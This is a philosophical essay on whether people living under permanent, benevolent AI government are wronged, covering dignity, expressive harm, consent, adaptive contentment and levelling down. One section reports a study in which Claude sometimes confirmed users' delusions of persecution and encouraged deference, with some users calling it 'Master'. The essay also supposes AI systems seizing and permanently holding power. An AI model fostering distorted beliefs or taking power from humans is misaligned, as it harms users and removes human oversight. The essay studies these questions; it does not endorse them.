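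Margalit thinks only humans can humiliate, but Etinson sees no reason to agree. Many people find the memory loss of dementia humiliating, though nobody inflicts it on them. But this kind of humiliation depends on what a society considers shameful, and people are rarely ashamed of something they share with everyone, such as being unable to fly. After a few generations under an AI that has no experiences, having no say in the law might seem just as normal. It would seem less normal under AI persons, because they would have the say that humans lacked.

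Kant thought people owe it to themselves not to be servile. He told his readers to be no man's lackey, to refuse favours they could do without, and not to kneel even to venerate heavenly objects. Etinson calls such rules absurd in many ways, and it would be harsh to blame Marta for accepting medicine from the only government there is. But she is in real danger of becoming servile. She can get the laws she wants only by asking, so flattery could easily become a habit.

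In a 1973 essay, Thomas Hill traced servility to a failure to understand or properly value one's own rights. A prisoner who bows to avoid a beating is not servile if he knows that he deserves better. Likewise, Marta could be polite to her rulers all her life without being servile, as long as she never concluded that humans were fit only to ask. Her grandchildren might find this harder because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is difficult to respect ourselves if others don't respect us. Even if they kept their self-respect, they would still have lost their rank.

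### Does dignity add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in 2003, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. The philosopher Michael Rosen asks what we would lose if the Universal Declaration of Human Rights left out the word "dignity" and said only that people are born free and equal in rights. If we would lose nothing, Marta need only ask what AI rule does to her welfare and autonomy. Her welfare is excellent, and she has more control over her private life than most people have ever had.

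Etinson answers this kind of doubt by comparing two killings. In one, a robber shoots Charlie in the chest during a struggle over a backpack. In the other, the robbers make him kneel and shoot him from behind. Either way, Charlie loses his life and all his future choices, but making him kneel also degrades him. Dignity and autonomy can even conflict. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing" over the protests of Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who earned money by letting people throw him. The judges may have been wrong, but they were clearly not protecting his autonomy.

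Dignity is harder to distinguish from equal standing. Etinson concludes that human dignity concerns people's basic status as equals in society. So if AI persons rule Marta, she should not count her inferior standing and her loss of dignity as two separate wrongs.

Dignity may give a person ruled by AI a complaint that Kolodny's theory does not. If the AI has no conscious experience, she is beneath nobody and so has no claim against inferiority, but she may still have lost rank. Waldron's single caste has nobody below it and ranks high because of the rights its members hold. By the same reasoning, people who lost the most important of those rights would rank lower even if nobody stood above them. Similarly, a lord whose title is abolished in a revolution loses rank even though no one else receives the title.

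Macklin could reply that Marta has simply lost a political right, and that talk of rank exaggerates the loss. But we need to explain why losing the vote is worse than losing the right to hunt deer, even for someone who would much rather hunt than vote. Waldron's explanation is that a vote makes Marta one of the people a government has to consult.

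## Can people be wronged by what their subordination expresses?

A government that never has to consult Marta might also be insulting her, which is a different complaint from the loss of rank. A manager whose factory burns down loses his position, but nobody has slighted him. An owner who calls her manager an idiot but keeps him on has slighted him without taking away his position. An expressive harm is a wrong or setback that lies in what an act or arrangement expresses about a person's worth. If AI rule expresses that humans are worth less, Marta may have a complaint even against a system that cannot outrank her.

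### How an act expresses an attitude

Anderson and Pildes hold in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that we express our attitudes towards people largely through the reasons we act on. Suppose a man stays away from his mother's hospital bed because he has flu and might infect her, while his brother stays away because hospitals are unpleasant. The brother's reason is callous, although avoiding unpleasantness would be a good reason to switch off the television.

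People can express an attitude without wanting to convey it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she hopes nobody will notice them. People can even express an attitude they don't have. Lawmakers who feel no contempt for Black people might take away their right to vote to please white constituents, and the law would still express contempt.

Anderson and Pildes judge what an act expresses by its public meaning, which depends on how the act fits with a community's history and other practices. In one of their examples, a white man arriving at a hotel drops his car keys into the hands of the first Black man he sees, who is wearing a business suit and carrying a briefcase. He sincerely protests that he meant no offence, but he has still insulted the other man by assuming he parks cars.

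The person an act is directed at can also be mistaken about what it expresses, and so can everyone else. Men in American offices used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful until feminists pointed out that men did not treat one another this way. An act's public meaning only has to be one that people could recognise if they thought hard enough about their own practices. So neither Marta's offence nor her rulers' claim that they meant well is enough to settle whether they wronged her.

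### Two identical swimming pools

Imagine that a segregated city builds two identical swimming pools, one for white residents and one for Black residents. Both pools have the same opening hours, and everyone has the same short walk from home. The arrangement is still badly wrong, and unequal access to swimming cannot be the reason.

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that separate schools are inherently unequal, even if their buildings and other tangible resources are equal. The judges relied partly on evidence that segregation made Black children feel inferior, but in later cases they struck down segregated beaches, buses and golf courses without asking for such evidence. Anderson and Pildes think the later approach was right, because otherwise a state could demean people as long as they were tough enough to bear it. On their reading, segregation expresses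 the idea that Black people are a kind of pollutant from which white people need protection.

Another explanation is based on people's standing. Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, finds something compelling in the idea that discrimination is wrong when it unjustly subordinates some people to others. She gives the example of the Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation in the American South. Someone who takes this view could say that the identical pools are wrong because they help maintain an inferior class, and that their message matters only because it contributes to this.

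The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to draw distinctions between people when doing so demeans them. On her account, one person demeans another if she expresses that he is less worthy of concern and respect than others and also has power over him. A headmaster who calls a pupil worthless demeans him, but a pupil who says the same to his headmaster is merely rude, because he lacks that power. Marta's rulers clearly have enough power to demean her, so whether they do depends on whether they express that she is worth less.

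### Worth less, or only worse at deciding?

The rulers could say that they exclude humans because humans decide badly, not because humans are worth less. Similarly, hospitals don't let visitors perform operations, and visitors don't take this to mean that they matter less than surgeons.

One way to test this explanation is to look at how the rulers treat one another. Suppose some AI persons only compose music and know no more about taxation than Marta does. If they have a say in the tax code and she doesn't, competence is not the real reason for excluding her.

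It also matters which decisions the rulers keep for themselves. Choosing between a lake and a meadow for a new park takes little expertise, and kind rulers might leave such choices to people. But some major decisions are also partly matters of taste, such as whether a country should be crowded and lively or spacious and quiet. An AI might predict better than Marta what each kind of country would be like, but it could give her the predictions and let people choose. If it could do this without any drawback and still refused, a lack of skill on her part would not explain the refusal.

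The permanence of humans' subordination is even harder to explain by competence. A woman who loses her driving licence because of poor eyesight can normally apply again if her sight improves. If the law barred her for life whatever happened to her eyes, the ban would no longer seem to be about eyesight. Similarly, humans in the base case have no way to regain a say, however wise later generations become. Even if the rulers were certain, after careful study, that no generation would ever be good enough, they would lose nothing by promising to reconsider if one were.

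So excluding people from power means different things in different versions of the base case. Rulers express a low opinion of human judgment if they set the same standard for everyone, let people decide whatever they safely can and stay willing to reconsider. If they do none of this, they express the view that humans count for less.

### What rulers and builders express

AI persons act for reasons, so they can express contempt much as people do, and they cannot undo it just by saying that they respect humans. Anderson and Pildes distinguish expressing an attitude from professing one. If a judge tells a vicious criminal that his crime was horrific and then lets him go unpunished, the public will conclude that she didn't mean it. AI persons might begin every law by declaring that humans are their equals, but this would not be convincing if no human ever had a say in making the laws. Such declarations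 can even backfire. A sign saying that Jews are welcome to use a public toilet would make people wonder why anyone thought it necessary.

It is less clear whether a ruler without conscious experience can express anything. Anderson and Pildes say we can attribute attitudes to a state if we can sensibly interpret its actions as resulting from reasons. By that standard, if an AI's criterion gave a human life less weight than a damaged server, we could say that the AI placed little value on human life. But they also think a group can have attitudes only if its members can understand themselves as expressing them, and a system without experience presumably has no understanding of itself.

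Their example of an expressive harm suggests how to treat this case. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, they show disregard for you as well as leaving a mess. If a strong wind blows the bottles over from their bin, you have the same mess to clear up, but nobody has shown you disregard. An AI without experience is like the wind, except that somebody may have chosen what it would do. In that case, any insult comes from the people who built it and put it in charge.

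The people who handed government to a machine could insult Marta even though the machine has no rank. At the club with no gold members, the silver members would have good reason to feel insulted if the committee had kept them out of the dining room because it thought them unfit to eat there. Likewise, if people handed over government because they despised ordinary voters, they would have insulted those voters, and Marta too if they expected her generation to be no better.

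Other builders might have had better reasons, such as ending a plague that no human government could control. They also gave up their own power. A man who hands his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking doesn't insult himself, and a generation that distrusted its own judgment might have been humble rather than contemptuous. But the builders gave up everyone else's power too, including Marta's. They treated her with some respect if they thought about her and saw no safer choice. If they never thought about her, they were more like teenagers who blare a car horn late at night to fetch a friend. Anderson and Pildes think the teenagers express disregard for the neighbours by failing to consider them, even though they mean nothing by it.

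### When nobody decided

If people hand decisions to AI one after another and nobody chooses the overall result, it may be impossible to find an attitude behind that result. For Anderson and Pildes, a group has an attitude only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. Suppose snow buries a street and each neighbour starts digging on her own. They all want to clear the street, but they are not yet clearing it together, because none of them has an obligation to the others to keep digging. Firms and ministries that each delegate their own decisions to AI are in a similar position. Each may have a respectable reason for delegating, but they have never agreed on a view of human beings.

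Koppelman (2001) points out in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism* that this theory of groups fits badly with cases of thoughtlessness. The neighbours who toss bottles have not collectively committed themselves to being careless. So a defender of expressive theories has to accept either that the drift towards AI rule, taken as a whole, expresses nothing, or that groups can express attitudes in some looser way.

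The compliments in American offices suggest a looser way for a practice to express something. Presumably nobody designed that custom, but it expressed a low view of women as workers because of how it fitted with everything else in those offices. However, particular men kept it going, and each of them could have stopped. The early stages of a handover to AI would be similar. A town clerk who stops opening residents' letters because a system has already settled what the town will do treats the residents as people whose views make no difference.

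Silence can also be insulting. If the wind blows your neighbours' bottles onto your lawn and the neighbours walk past every day for a month without mentioning it, they are being rude, even though they didn't cause the mess. Anderson and Pildes similarly hold that failing to acknowledge someone, when the situation calls for it, can withdraw the standing that person had. A government that could see its citizens losing control and said nothing would be treating their loss as unimportant.

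By Marta's time, people may no longer have a choice about keeping the arrangement going. She could then object to what people expressed while they still had one, but rule by an AI system without experience might no longer express anything about her.

### Is a message enough to wrong someone?

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Expressive theories of law* (2000) that such theories are not persuasive. As Koppelman describes the argument, Adler considers utilitarianism, other theories that judge acts by their consequences, theories of moral constraints and theories specific to politics, and finds none in which an expressive harm counts as an injury in itself. An official insult may damage someone's self-respect, lower her social position or deprive her of other goods, but if it has no such effect, Adler sees no harm.

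Koppelman answers with an imaginary king, Rex III, who stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on people's official papers and fines them for walking in the park. All his other subjects think he is an obnoxious idiot and set up a fund that pays the fines. His victims keep their self-esteem and the regard of their neighbours. Adler's argument seems to imply that these victims have nothing to complain about, which is hard to believe. There are real cases somewhat like this, such as Vermont's decision in 2000 to offer same-sex couples "civil unions" with all the tangible benefits of marriage but not the name.

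Koppelman says Adler overlooks a tradition, led by Rousseau and Hegel, which holds that people need and deserve recognition from one another. Tourists once stepped into a private lift at the US Supreme Court and asked the Black man standing there for the first floor. He was Justice Thurgood Marshall. He pretended to operate the lift and later enjoyed telling the story. The tourists had insulted him even though he seems to have suffered no distress.

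Steven D. Smith, another legal scholar, asked Koppelman whether this was an argument about consequences, since going without something we need is a bad consequence. This matters for Marta because, if recognition is only a need, her husband and friends might meet it. Koppelman replies that the wrong to Marshall was complete before anything followed from it, and that Rousseau and Hegel thought politics turns the desire for recognition into a right. In Rousseau's social contract, each person gains the same right over others that they gain over him, but Marta has no such right over her rulers. Koppelman says he has described these theories without defending them, so a sceptic can still reject them.

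The dispute is also narrower than it looks. In a later reply, Adler says he meant to discuss only theories about linguistic meaning, and agrees with Anderson and Pildes that the two sides have "failed to join issue". His argument therefore bears more on what Marta's rulers might proclaim about humans than on their reasons for excluding them. The case of Rex is still a problem for a further claim that Koppelman attributes to Adler, that an inferior legal status does no harm in itself.

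### Is it an insult to have no vote?

Many philosophers defend democracy by saying that excluding people from power insults them. Kolodny thinks this defence fails. In *The labors of justice*, Howard sets out Kolodny's reasons and then tries to rescue the defence.

Excluding people from government doesn't necessarily suggest that their interests don't matter, because a government can exclude them on the grounds that this serves their interests better. Defenders of colonialism used to claim this, usually as a pretext, but in the base case it would be true.

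Marta's exclusion might suggest instead that she would vote for unjust laws. Kolodny thinks there is nothing obviously wrong with telling people this, especially with good evidence. Her exclusion also need not imply that she doesn't know what is good for her. Her rulers can admire how she runs her own life and still doubt her judgment about criminal law.

A true judgment can still insult people when it is a bad reason for how they are treated. The State Equality Board that Anderson imagined would insult the people it called ugly even if it judged their looks accurately. So a defender of AI rule can't show that a judgment of lesser competence is no insult just by showing that it is true. But competence, unlike looks, is relevant to government, so Marta has to explain why her lesser competence is not a good enough reason to exclude her.

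Howard's explanation is based on duties and develops a passing remark of Waldron's. Every moral agent has a duty to help create and maintain just institutions. Much of that work is deciding what justice requires and turning it into law, and everyone is morally required to take part in it. Excluding someone from it amounts to telling her "This isn't your business", as if she were not the kind of being who has duties of justice. The insult doesn't depend on how well she would vote, because people who are likely to neglect a duty still have it.

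This version avoids Kolodny's objections, but having a duty does not always entitle a person to take part. Suppose a child is drowning and a lifeguard is already pulling her out. A weak swimmer on the beach also has a duty to help, but the lifeguard doesn't insult him by telling him to stay out of the water. Howard can accept this because he thinks democracy is only the default, and that citizens may, for example, leave monetary policy to a central bank if this serves justice.

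He even allows that people could in principle be right to give up a decision permanently, if they had excellent reason to expect more just results. In practice he thinks this would be irresponsible, because human beings are fallible and need to be able to reconsider. This objection applies strongly to the people who made AI rule irreversible, since they could hardly have been certain it would turn out well. It is weaker against the rulers in the base case, who never abuse their power but might still make honest mistakes about justice.

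Marta has a better argument on questions where people reasonably disagree. In Howard's preferred version of his theory, nobody may take a question away from citizens when the arguments on both sides are about equally good, because neither side is then misusing its capacity to reason about justice. His example is whether justice requires exempting people from laws that burden their religious practices. If an AI found a decisive argument that humans had missed, it could publish it and let them consider it. But some disputes may have no decisive argument, and a ruler that settled these alone would have no better answer to offer in exchange for Marta's say.

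### Insult without subordination, and subordination without insult

Marshall's story shows that people can insult someone who has not lost any standing. Someone can also lose standing without being insulted. Suppose AI persons seized power to stop a nuclear war and now rule with regret. They apologise every year, and they would step down if they could do so without restarting the war. They express no contempt for Marta, but she still ranks below them.

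In most versions of the base case, however, Marta is insulted only if she already has a claim to a say. Her neighbours don't insult her when they decide, without consulting her, where they will go on holiday, because she has no claim to a say in that. Howard's argument assumes that governing is partly her job. If it isn't, "this isn't your business" is true. So she cannot use the insult to prove that her rulers owe her a share in power. She needs another argument, such as Kolodny's claim against inferiority. If that argument succeeds, the insult makes the wrong worse.

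Marta's complaint is independent only if the reasons for excluding her were in some way contemptuous. On Hellman's account, only someone with power over Marta can demean her, but a headmaster who is entitled to run a school can still demean a pupil. Similarly, if the rulers gave votes to AI persons who judged no better than Marta, or the builders thought of people as vermin, she could object even if nobody owed her a vote. A job applicant may have no right to the job and still have a complaint against an employer who threw away her letter because of her surname.

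## Do prosperity, contentment or consent remove the complaint?

The applicant whose letter the employer threw in the bin may find a better job a week later and end up better off than if he had hired her, but he still treated her badly. Marta's rulers have a better defence than the employer, because AI rule itself produced her good fortune. They might add that she is happy with her life, and perhaps that her grandparents voted for AI rule.

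### Putting a price on standing

Suppose that the scores of 60 and 90 measure welfare per year, leaving aside any cost of low standing, and compare two lives of eighty years. Under human rule the total is 80 × 60 = 4,800, and under AI rule it is 80 × 90 = 7,200. If low standing costs a person *s* points a year, her total under AI rule is

80 × (90 − *s*),

which is less than 4,800 only if *s* is more than 30. If *s* were 10, she would still be 1,600 points ahead.

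Thirty points is half the value of a year under human rule. Many people who move to a richer country live there for decades without a vote, and few would say that lacking one takes away half of what makes life good. But emigrants can often go home or apply for citizenship, so we can learn little from their choices about a loss that nobody can undo.

John Stuart Mill may have thought the loss was much larger. *Equality as Reciprocity* (1992), a dissertation on his book *The Subjection of Women*, attributes to him the view that genuine happiness involves exercising our higher faculties, especially our moral sentiments, and that these find adequate outlets only among equals. If that view is right, perhaps no medicine or income could bring Marta's life up to 90. But she has a husband, friends and customers who are her equals and give her moral sentiments plenty of outlets. It is hard to believe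 that she would lose 30 points a year from inequality with her rulers alone.

Marta might not feel the harm. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, quotes Parfit's suggestion that being servile may be bad for people even if it does not frustrate their desires or affect how their lives feel. If so, we could not measure *s* by asking Marta about her mood, but the harm may still be small.

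Someone who cares about equality might be satisfied with this calculation. *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* defends both relational and welfare egalitarianism but finds welfare egalitarianism more appealing. Welfare egalitarianism seeks to balance raising each person's well-being with distributing it fairly. If welfare and its distribution are all that matter, Marta's low standing matters only through its effects on them.

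### A claim that a gain can outweigh

Others think equal standing is something people have a claim to, rather than a benefit to be added to their other benefits. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way you stop to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. You are right to break the promise, but you still owe your friend an explanation and probably another lunch, because the cyclist's injury outweighs her claim without cancelling it. If she had phoned that morning to call off lunch, she would have cancelled the claim herself, and you would owe her nothing.

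A benefit can also outweigh a person's claim without cancelling it, even when that person receives the benefit. Suppose a surgeon operates on a man who has refused surgery, and this gives him ten more years of life. He may be very glad of those years and still object that the decision was his. Likewise, 2,400 extra points might justify AI rule, but Marta would still have her claim. The rulers would owe it to her to keep no more power than her gains required, and to give back any power those gains no longer depended on.

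If Marta's rulers raised her income to make up for her lost share in government, she could still object that she never agreed to sell it and that they had decided on the compensation without her too. Suppose a neighbour cuts down your apple tree while you are away and leaves twice the price you would have accepted for it. The money more than covers the apples, but you never agreed to sell.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further and holds that no reward can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy, meaning their capacity to decide the course of their own lives. This is too strong if it covers the loss of a say in government. Suppose a woman called Ines has an inherited disease that only AI medicine can treat. Her life would score 20 a year under human rule and 90 under AI rule. She doesn't care about politics and would never have voted. It would be strange to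 tell her that the treatment doesn't make up for losing her vote.

Ines's neighbour Tomas is worse off under AI rule. Under human rule he would have been mayor of their town, with a score of 80. AI rule would raise his score to 85 if he didn't mind losing his standing, but he minds enough to lower it by 15 points, to 70. Together they still gain 60 points from AI rule. AI rule also does better if we compare their individual losses, since Ines would lose 70 points under human rule and Tomas loses only 10 under AI rule.

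But this calculation counts Tomas's standing as worth 15 points and Ines's as worth nothing, because he minds losing it and she doesn't. How much people mind is a poor measure of what they are owed, since it would give a vain man a strong complaint about his position and a woman brought up to expect nothing a weak one. If standing is a claim, Ines and Tomas have the same claim, and she can't give up his by deciding not to press her own. Her cure is a reply to his complaint only if it depends on AI rule. If AI doctors could have treated her under a human government, taking away his say in public affairs did nothing for her.

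### Happy slaves and contented subjects

Krook recounts that in the late 1850s the writer George Fitzhugh defended slavery by calling the enslaved people of the American South the happiest people in the world, and the politician James Henry Hammond described them as content and unaspiring. Northern visitors had noticed enslaved people singing in the fields. Frederick Douglass wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy, and that their singing was no better evidence of contentment than a castaway's singing on a desolate island.

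Krook concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. He applies this to an AI that acts in humanity's best interests but decides what people eat, whom they date and what work they do. Marta makes all these choices herself, so her loss is smaller. Resting her complaint on a claim about psychology is also risky. Many people have presumably been happy under kings they could not remove, and if Marta's complaint depended on her being secretly miserable, she would have no complaint in the base case.

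A better reason to reject Fitzhugh's argument is that even if an enslaved man really had been happy, his owner would have wronged him by holding him as property. So a person's contentment does not prove that nobody has wronged her. But this doesn't show that Marta's rulers wrong her, because slavery involved much that they never do, such as selling people's children.

Marta's contentment may be an adaptive preference, which people form when they come to want only what they can get. She grew up in a world where no human governed, and this may be why governing does not interest her. Krook's account suggests that such a preference could become stronger as people lost the skill of making decisions, since someone who can no longer follow a budget debate is unlikely to miss taking part in it.

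However, circumstances shape every preference. If Marta had grown up in a family of politicians, she might have loved politics for equally accidental reasons. If we dismiss her contentment as false, we treat her as a poor judge of her own life, which is similar to how her rulers view her judgment of public affairs.

We can instead believe her and deny that this settles the matter. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs when a drunk driver hits him. He takes up chess, comes to love it, and says sincerely that he would not want his old life back. His happiness is real, but the driver cannot use it as a defence.

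Marta may be in subjection without "felt subjection", a phrase from the title of Aaron Chipp-Miller's paper *Felt Subjection and Relational Equality* (2026). People who feel subjected have an extra grievance, because the feeling itself is unpleasant. Valliere cites Kolodny to show that people can have a complaint about unequal power and authority even when nobody recognises them as inferiors. This fits badly with Pettit's reading, on which the parties must be aware of the greater power. Kolodny's view seems more plausible, since otherwise rulers could remove a complaint by keeping their subjects from noticing their position.

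### How people defer to AI now

Some people already defer to AI, which a defender of AI rule might take as a sign that they would be content under it. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of these ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

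The most common severe type was the potential to distort users' beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users, for example, immediately regretted sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

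About one conversation in three hundred involved a severely vulnerable user. Severe "authority projection", the researchers' term for users treating the AI as a sovereign or divine authority, was notably rarer. Some of these users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers suggest that this could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

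This is weak evidence about how people would feel as a subordinate class. Someone who calls Claude "Master" can end the conversation and still vote, and Claude has no power to punish her. Some of these conversations were role-play, and in others users made Claude call them "Master". The thumbs-up ratings came from people who chose to rate a conversation, and may show only that they enjoyed it. Potential for distortion was also most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, so people were often seeking guidance on the private matters that Marta's rulers leave to her.

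The researchers also did not set out to measure standing. They say deference is not disempowering in itself. They count a person as empowered within her situation if she understands it, judges by her own values and acts on them. They note that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. Marta could be too, even if she had no power over her government.

Their results are a reason to be careful about reports of contentment. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs with Claude's encouragement went on believing them and expressed no regret. If Marta's rulers surveyed their subjects and found them satisfied, the rulers would also need to know whether the subjects understood their position.

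### Agreeing to be ruled

Unlike contentment, consent can cancel a claim, as your friend would have done by calling off lunch. Suppose that 90% of adults voted for AI rule in the year it began, and that Tomas voted against it. People who lose a vote normally have some reason to accept the result because they can campaign to reverse it, but this vote took that chance away. Rousseau said that the English were free only while electing their parliament and were slaves the rest of the time. Wilson asks whether citizens in Kolodny's ideal democracy would be in a similar position between elections. Those citizens would at least have another election to come, unlike people who had voted to give up elections.

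Suppose instead that everyone voted for AI rule. An adult who understood it and freely agreed to it could hardly complain that the rulers had imposed it on her. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can autonomously choose to be subservient, but a novice who vows to obey an abbot may know exactly what she is doing, and it would be condescending to tell her otherwise.

A woman who consented to AI rule and later changed her mind would be in a different position from one who still consented. A novice can leave her order, but an irrevocable agreement made at thirty still binds a woman at seventy, when she knows far more about what she agreed to. Binding oneself for a while can make sense. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to overpower his judgment, and they untied him when the ship had passed. A woman who wants to leave after forty years under AI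 rule has not lost her judgment in that way. If the rulers could release her and refused, they would need a better reason than her vote forty years earlier.

If AI came to rule gradually, people may never have voted on it. Threet's *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* is about hierarchies that emerge from many free choices, none of them malicious. A woman who lets an AI fill in her tax return and a mayor who lets one plan the bus routes each consent to that use of AI, but neither has agreed to a government that nobody can remove. Similarly, people who shop online have not agreed to close the shops in their town.

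Marta was born later and never consented to AI rule. A defender of AI rule could reply that hardly anyone consents to the government they are born under. That is true, but a democracy lets each generation change what it inherits, which partly makes up for the missing consent. The defender could also say that Marta would have agreed if asked, but the surgeon might say the same about his patient. If the rulers are confident that she would agree, they could ask her and abide by her answer.

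The non-identity problem offers another defence of what earlier generations did to people like Marta. AI rule changed where people lived and worked and whom they met, so under human rule her parents would probably have had different children or none. If so, she cannot complain that AI rule made her life worse than it would have been. But her rulers also cannot claim to have raised her life from 60 to 90, because she would never have lived the life at 60. Her claim against inferiority, which Kolodny thinks she has from birth, does not depend on such a comparison. Similarly, the daughter of two enslaved people who met on a plantation has a claim to be free, even though she may owe her existence to slavery.

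### One lifetime under permanent rule

If AI rule had ended the day after Marta died, every day of her life might have been the same as under permanent rule, so it is not obvious what permanence adds to her complaint.

Sharp points out that rotating officials reduces the time people spend under any particular person, but AI rule that continues after Marta's death does not lengthen her subjection. Another thousand years of it would give many more people a complaint, but if we consider complaints one person at a time, theirs would not make hers stronger.

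Being unable to leave does affect her while she is alive, but this is separate from permanence. A permanent government could still let people leave, and one that lasted only eighty years could keep everyone in.

Permanence also takes away the hope of change. Susan B. Anthony helped to win American women the right to vote, though she died in 1906, fourteen years before the Constitution guaranteed it. If Marta spent her life campaigning against permanent AI rule, she could not bring its end any closer. She has therefore lost the chance to help bring about a change, even one she would not have lived to see. Ines might not care about this, but Tomas probably would.

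Finally, permanent rulers cannot justify their power as a temporary measure. Governments ask citizens to accept unusual restrictions during a war or an epidemic on the understanding that the restrictions will end. Krook compares rule by a benevolent AI to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them in her own interests. A guardian can tell a woman recovering from a head injury that his authority should end when she is well again. If AI systems were governing only until people had recovered from a terrible war, Marta could think of her position as her share of a temporary burden, even if she died before it was over. Permanent rulers have to tell her that humans belong in this position. Permanence therefore makes her subjection harder to justify to her, even though it does not make it last longer.

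### Making everyone worse off

If low standing is bad, it seems that ending AI rule would be an improvement in at least one way, even if it made everyone poorer and sicker. This resembles what Parfit called the levelling-down objection to the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. If that view is right, a misfortune that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be good in one way, although it helps nobody. In O'Neill's example, half the people in one society have a welfare of 100 and the other half have 150, while everyone in a second society has 99. It seems absurd to say that the second society is better in any way. It might seem just as absurd to say that replacing AI rule at a welfare of 90 with human rule at 60 would be an improvement in any way.

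O'Neill answers that it depends on how people in the two societies live together. The first might be an affluent class society full of servility, domination and exploitation, while the second might have no classes. The second would then be better in one way, and perhaps better overall, because equal relationships have value beyond their effects on welfare. If only the numbers had changed, O'Neill would agree that making them equal achieved nothing.

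He also stresses, as Parfit did, that a change can be better in one way without being better overall. An egalitarian can therefore object to the inequality of AI rule and still vote to keep it, if they think its benefits outweigh that inequality.

Marta would still have to show that levelling down would benefit *her*. O'Neill thinks it nearly always benefits someone in some respect, for instance by increasing their self-respect or freeing them from domination, even if they lose more than they gain. Marta could appeal to these benefits. O'Neill also considers a case in which levelling down benefits nobody in any respect, and says that equal relationships might still have impersonal value. That value would not give Marta a complaint of her own. She needs neither argument if she has a claim to equal standing.

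In O'Neill's most extreme case, a class society with half its people at 150 and half at 100 becomes one where everyone is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other. Even an egalitarian has no reason to welcome this change. Ending AI rule might produce such a society if the old human hierarchies returned, so an objection to low standing supports ending AI rule only if people would relate more equally afterwards.

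Even if they would, the loss would not fall evenly. Tomas would go from 70 to 80 and get back his say in public affairs. Ines would get back her say too, but would fall from 90 to 20. She would have a much stronger complaint against ending AI rule than he has against keeping it. If no arrangement could both treat her disease and give him a say, it would be right to keep AI rule. Her need for treatment would outweigh his claim, as the cyclist's injury outweighed your friend's claim, but Tomas would never get anything like another lunch to make up for his loss.
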